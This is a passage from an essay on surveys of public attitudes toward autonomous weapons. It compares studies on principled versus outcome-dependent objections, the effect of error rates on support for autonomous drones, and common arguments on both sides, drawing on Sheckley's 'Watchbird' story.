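In an earlier American survey, reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons. Opposition was stronger among military personnel than among the general public, and strongest among troops on active duty, so people who know a lot about war object to the weapons too.

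Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people more detailed questions. Respondents rated six military uses of artificial intelligence from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were not lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three were choosing possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. On a separate scale, respondents rated their agreement with three statements of principle, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

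| Country | Average rating of fully autonomous lethal force | Average agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.71 |

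The two columns are hard to reconcile. On average, people in every country agreed that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, and in most countries they agreed strongly. Yet only the British gave a machine that makes these decisions on its own an average rating below 4, the middle of the scale. Many people must have accepted the principle without condemning a weapon that violates it.

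Perhaps the respondents thought the principle could be outweighed by the need to defend a country. But people easily agree with "never" before anyone mentions an exception, and the question about the weapon referred to "enemy units", which could be empty vehicles. Those who endorsed the statements of principle more strongly did rate the weapon lower, but only by about 0.17 points for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers differ). Believing that artificial intelligence benefits society had a larger effect, raising the rating by about 0.74 points.

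The ratings may also overstate how accepting people are. Respondents could say they were unable to assess a question, and in France more than a quarter did so rather than judge any of the six uses. People with stronger principled objections were more likely to give no rating at all, so the averages probably leave out some of the weapon's opponents.

Jungherr and colleagues deliberately measured objections of principle rather than ones that depend on results, and they did not vary how well the machine performed. Their survey therefore cannot show how many people would change their minds about a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

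### When the machine does better than people

The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran one of the first experiments to vary the machine's usefulness. Some of his American respondents read that autonomous weapons would be more effective than other weapons, and others read that they would not be. Some also read that the weapons would protect American troops. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) reports opposition when he gave no context, but significantly more support when the weapons seemed more necessary.

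Carpenter had already criticised the experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a reply to Horowitz's defence of it. She compared his questions to a ticking-bomb scenario, because he asked people to consider military necessity and ignore matters such as harm to civilians. She thought this meant asking them to switch off their consciences. Her criticism is fair as a point about measuring conscience, but the experiment still shows that some opposition depended on the circumstances.

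Rosendorf and his co-authors came closer to the original dilemma by varying the danger to civilians. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force had found a suspected training camp in a village. Its commander could attack with a drone flown by a pilot or one that chose its own target, and participants had to say which they preferred.

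When the description gave no error rates, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The researchers told other groups that, in previous operations, the two drones had been equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, or that the piloted drone had been more likely to. The odds ratios they report imply that roughly 13 per cent chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal, roughly 60 per cent when it was slightly safer for civilians, and roughly two-thirds when it was much safer.

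Opposition fell by more than half once the machine was better than the pilot, but about a third of participants still preferred the pilot even when the machine was much better. The difference between the last two groups was small enough that it could be due to chance, which is surprising if the remaining opponents were waiting for the machine to save more lives. Some of them may have held the principle as an absolute, and others may not have believed the figures.

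Support in the first group was low partly because people believed the autonomous drone was less accurate. A separate sample of 300 people, who were given no error rates and asked to guess, put the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain the preference.

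Telling participants that military officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians did not increase support for the autonomous drone. In another sample, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Forty-one per cent thought it less ethical for a computer to kill than for a pilot to do so, but 71 per cent saw no difference between the two in human dignity.

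Accuracy probably shifts opinion outside the United States too. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, and found that information about the risk of mistakes had a similar effect in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

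People who changed their minds may still have had a moral objection. *Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) analysed two American surveys and found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on results, especially on whether civilians would be safer. An earlier version, *Morally Opposed* (2020), separates people with a "moral instinct" against the weapons from those whose moral concern is with outcomes. Someone who opposes a weapon because it will kill children has a moral objection, but should drop it if the weapon turns out to kill fewer of them.

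In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, medicine, law and war. This was partly because participants thought machines could not fully think or feel. The dislike persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting machines to advice or making them seem more expert showed some promise in reducing the aversion, but Bigman and Gray concluded that it was hard to eliminate.

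This seems to conflict with the drone experiment, but the questions were different. A good result in one case doesn't show that a machine is more reliable than a person, so participants could welcome the result and still distrust the machine. The drone experiment also forced people to choose between two ways of carrying out a strike, so someone who thought both were wrong could choose the autonomous drone only because it would kill fewer villagers.

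### What surveys cannot show

Campaigners sometimes cite polls as legal evidence against autonomous weapons. They argue that because most people oppose these weapons, they violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Horowitz replied that it was too early to say so, since opinion changed with how the weapons were described. Lawyers also disagree about what the clause means and whether a poll can measure public conscience.

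The majority could be wrong even if the law treated its opinion as decisive. If most people opposed the watchbird because they wrongly believed it made more mistakes than policemen, their opposition would be a poor reason to let people die. Majority support would not settle what the city owed the harmless people the watchbird killed. None of these surveys included the people most at risk from a particular machine, such as the residents whose illness resembles the signs of murder.

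Opinion is more relevant to Sparrow's objection, which rests partly on convention. The 71 per cent who saw no difference in dignity are evidence against it, but they were comparing two drones. They might have answered differently if they had compared a machine with a soldier face to face with his enemy.

### How people argue about it

Defenders often ask whether anyone could refuse a machine that stopped seventy per cent of murders. This is a reasonable way to separate principled objections from contingent ones, but a successful argument for the imaginary machine is not a reason to buy a real one. Participants in the drone experiment were given the error rates, while a mayor would have to find them out, perhaps from the company selling the machine.

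A poll that leaves out the machine's success rate isn't neutral either, because people guess the rate, and the guesses in the sample of 300 were pessimistic. An opponent who cites such a poll may therefore be reporting what people think of a machine that works very badly.

The label "killer robots" also encourages people to imagine a weapon built to hunt people, and it poorly describes a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Supporters choose flattering names, such as "Watchbird" and "Campus Guardian Angel", which emphasise whom the machine is supposed to protect and leave out what it might do to them. Jungherr and colleagues asked about a "defence system", and thought that describing an offensive weapon would probably have strengthened the link between principled objections and low ratings.

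People who appeal to future victims, as the government's representative does in Sheckley's story, often leave out the people the machine will kill by mistake. Sunstein and Vermeule made the same appeal for capital punishment, and it would also support torturing prisoners if that saved enough lives. Repeating the number of victims won't persuade an opponent who thinks the principle holds no matter how many lives are at stake.

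Another common argument is that rivals will build the machine anyway. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are already deploying such weapons. In the nine-country survey, people who saw artificial intelligence as riskier were slightly more willing to accept fully autonomous lethal force. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that fear of rivals might explain this odd result, but they could not test it.

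A rival's weapons can change how many lives are at stake, so they matter on a defeasible or threshold view but not on an absolute one, just as an enemy's use of torture does not make torture permissible. Even on a defeasible view, a government should ask whether building the machine would protect anyone from the rival's before accepting the argument. If each country builds it because the other might, both could end up less safe. The argument has little force for a police machine, because a city's murderers do not become more dangerous when another city buys watchbirds.

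Both sides also switch between arguing about the principle and arguing about how well real machines would work. An opponent says that machines must never decide to kill, but when someone describes Greco's victim, he replies that a real machine would make mistakes. If he is then offered a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the police, he returns to the principle. A defender may dismiss the principle by describing a perfect machine, and when someone points out the false alarms of a real one, he says that every technology has faults and that engineers will fix them.

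Someone can reasonably object to a machine both in principle and in practice, or think it permissible in principle but unready in practice. Heyns, for example, treats these as separate questions. It is a mistake to use one question to avoid answering the other.

Before a trial begins, a city could ask each side to write down what result would change its mind. A defender might say he would give up the machine if it killed more than one harmless person for every hundred victims it saved. An opponent might say he would accept it if it made half as many fatal mistakes as the police. If the opponent says no result would change his mind, his objection is absolute, and he should be ready to explain it to the family of the stranger Greco was about to shoot.
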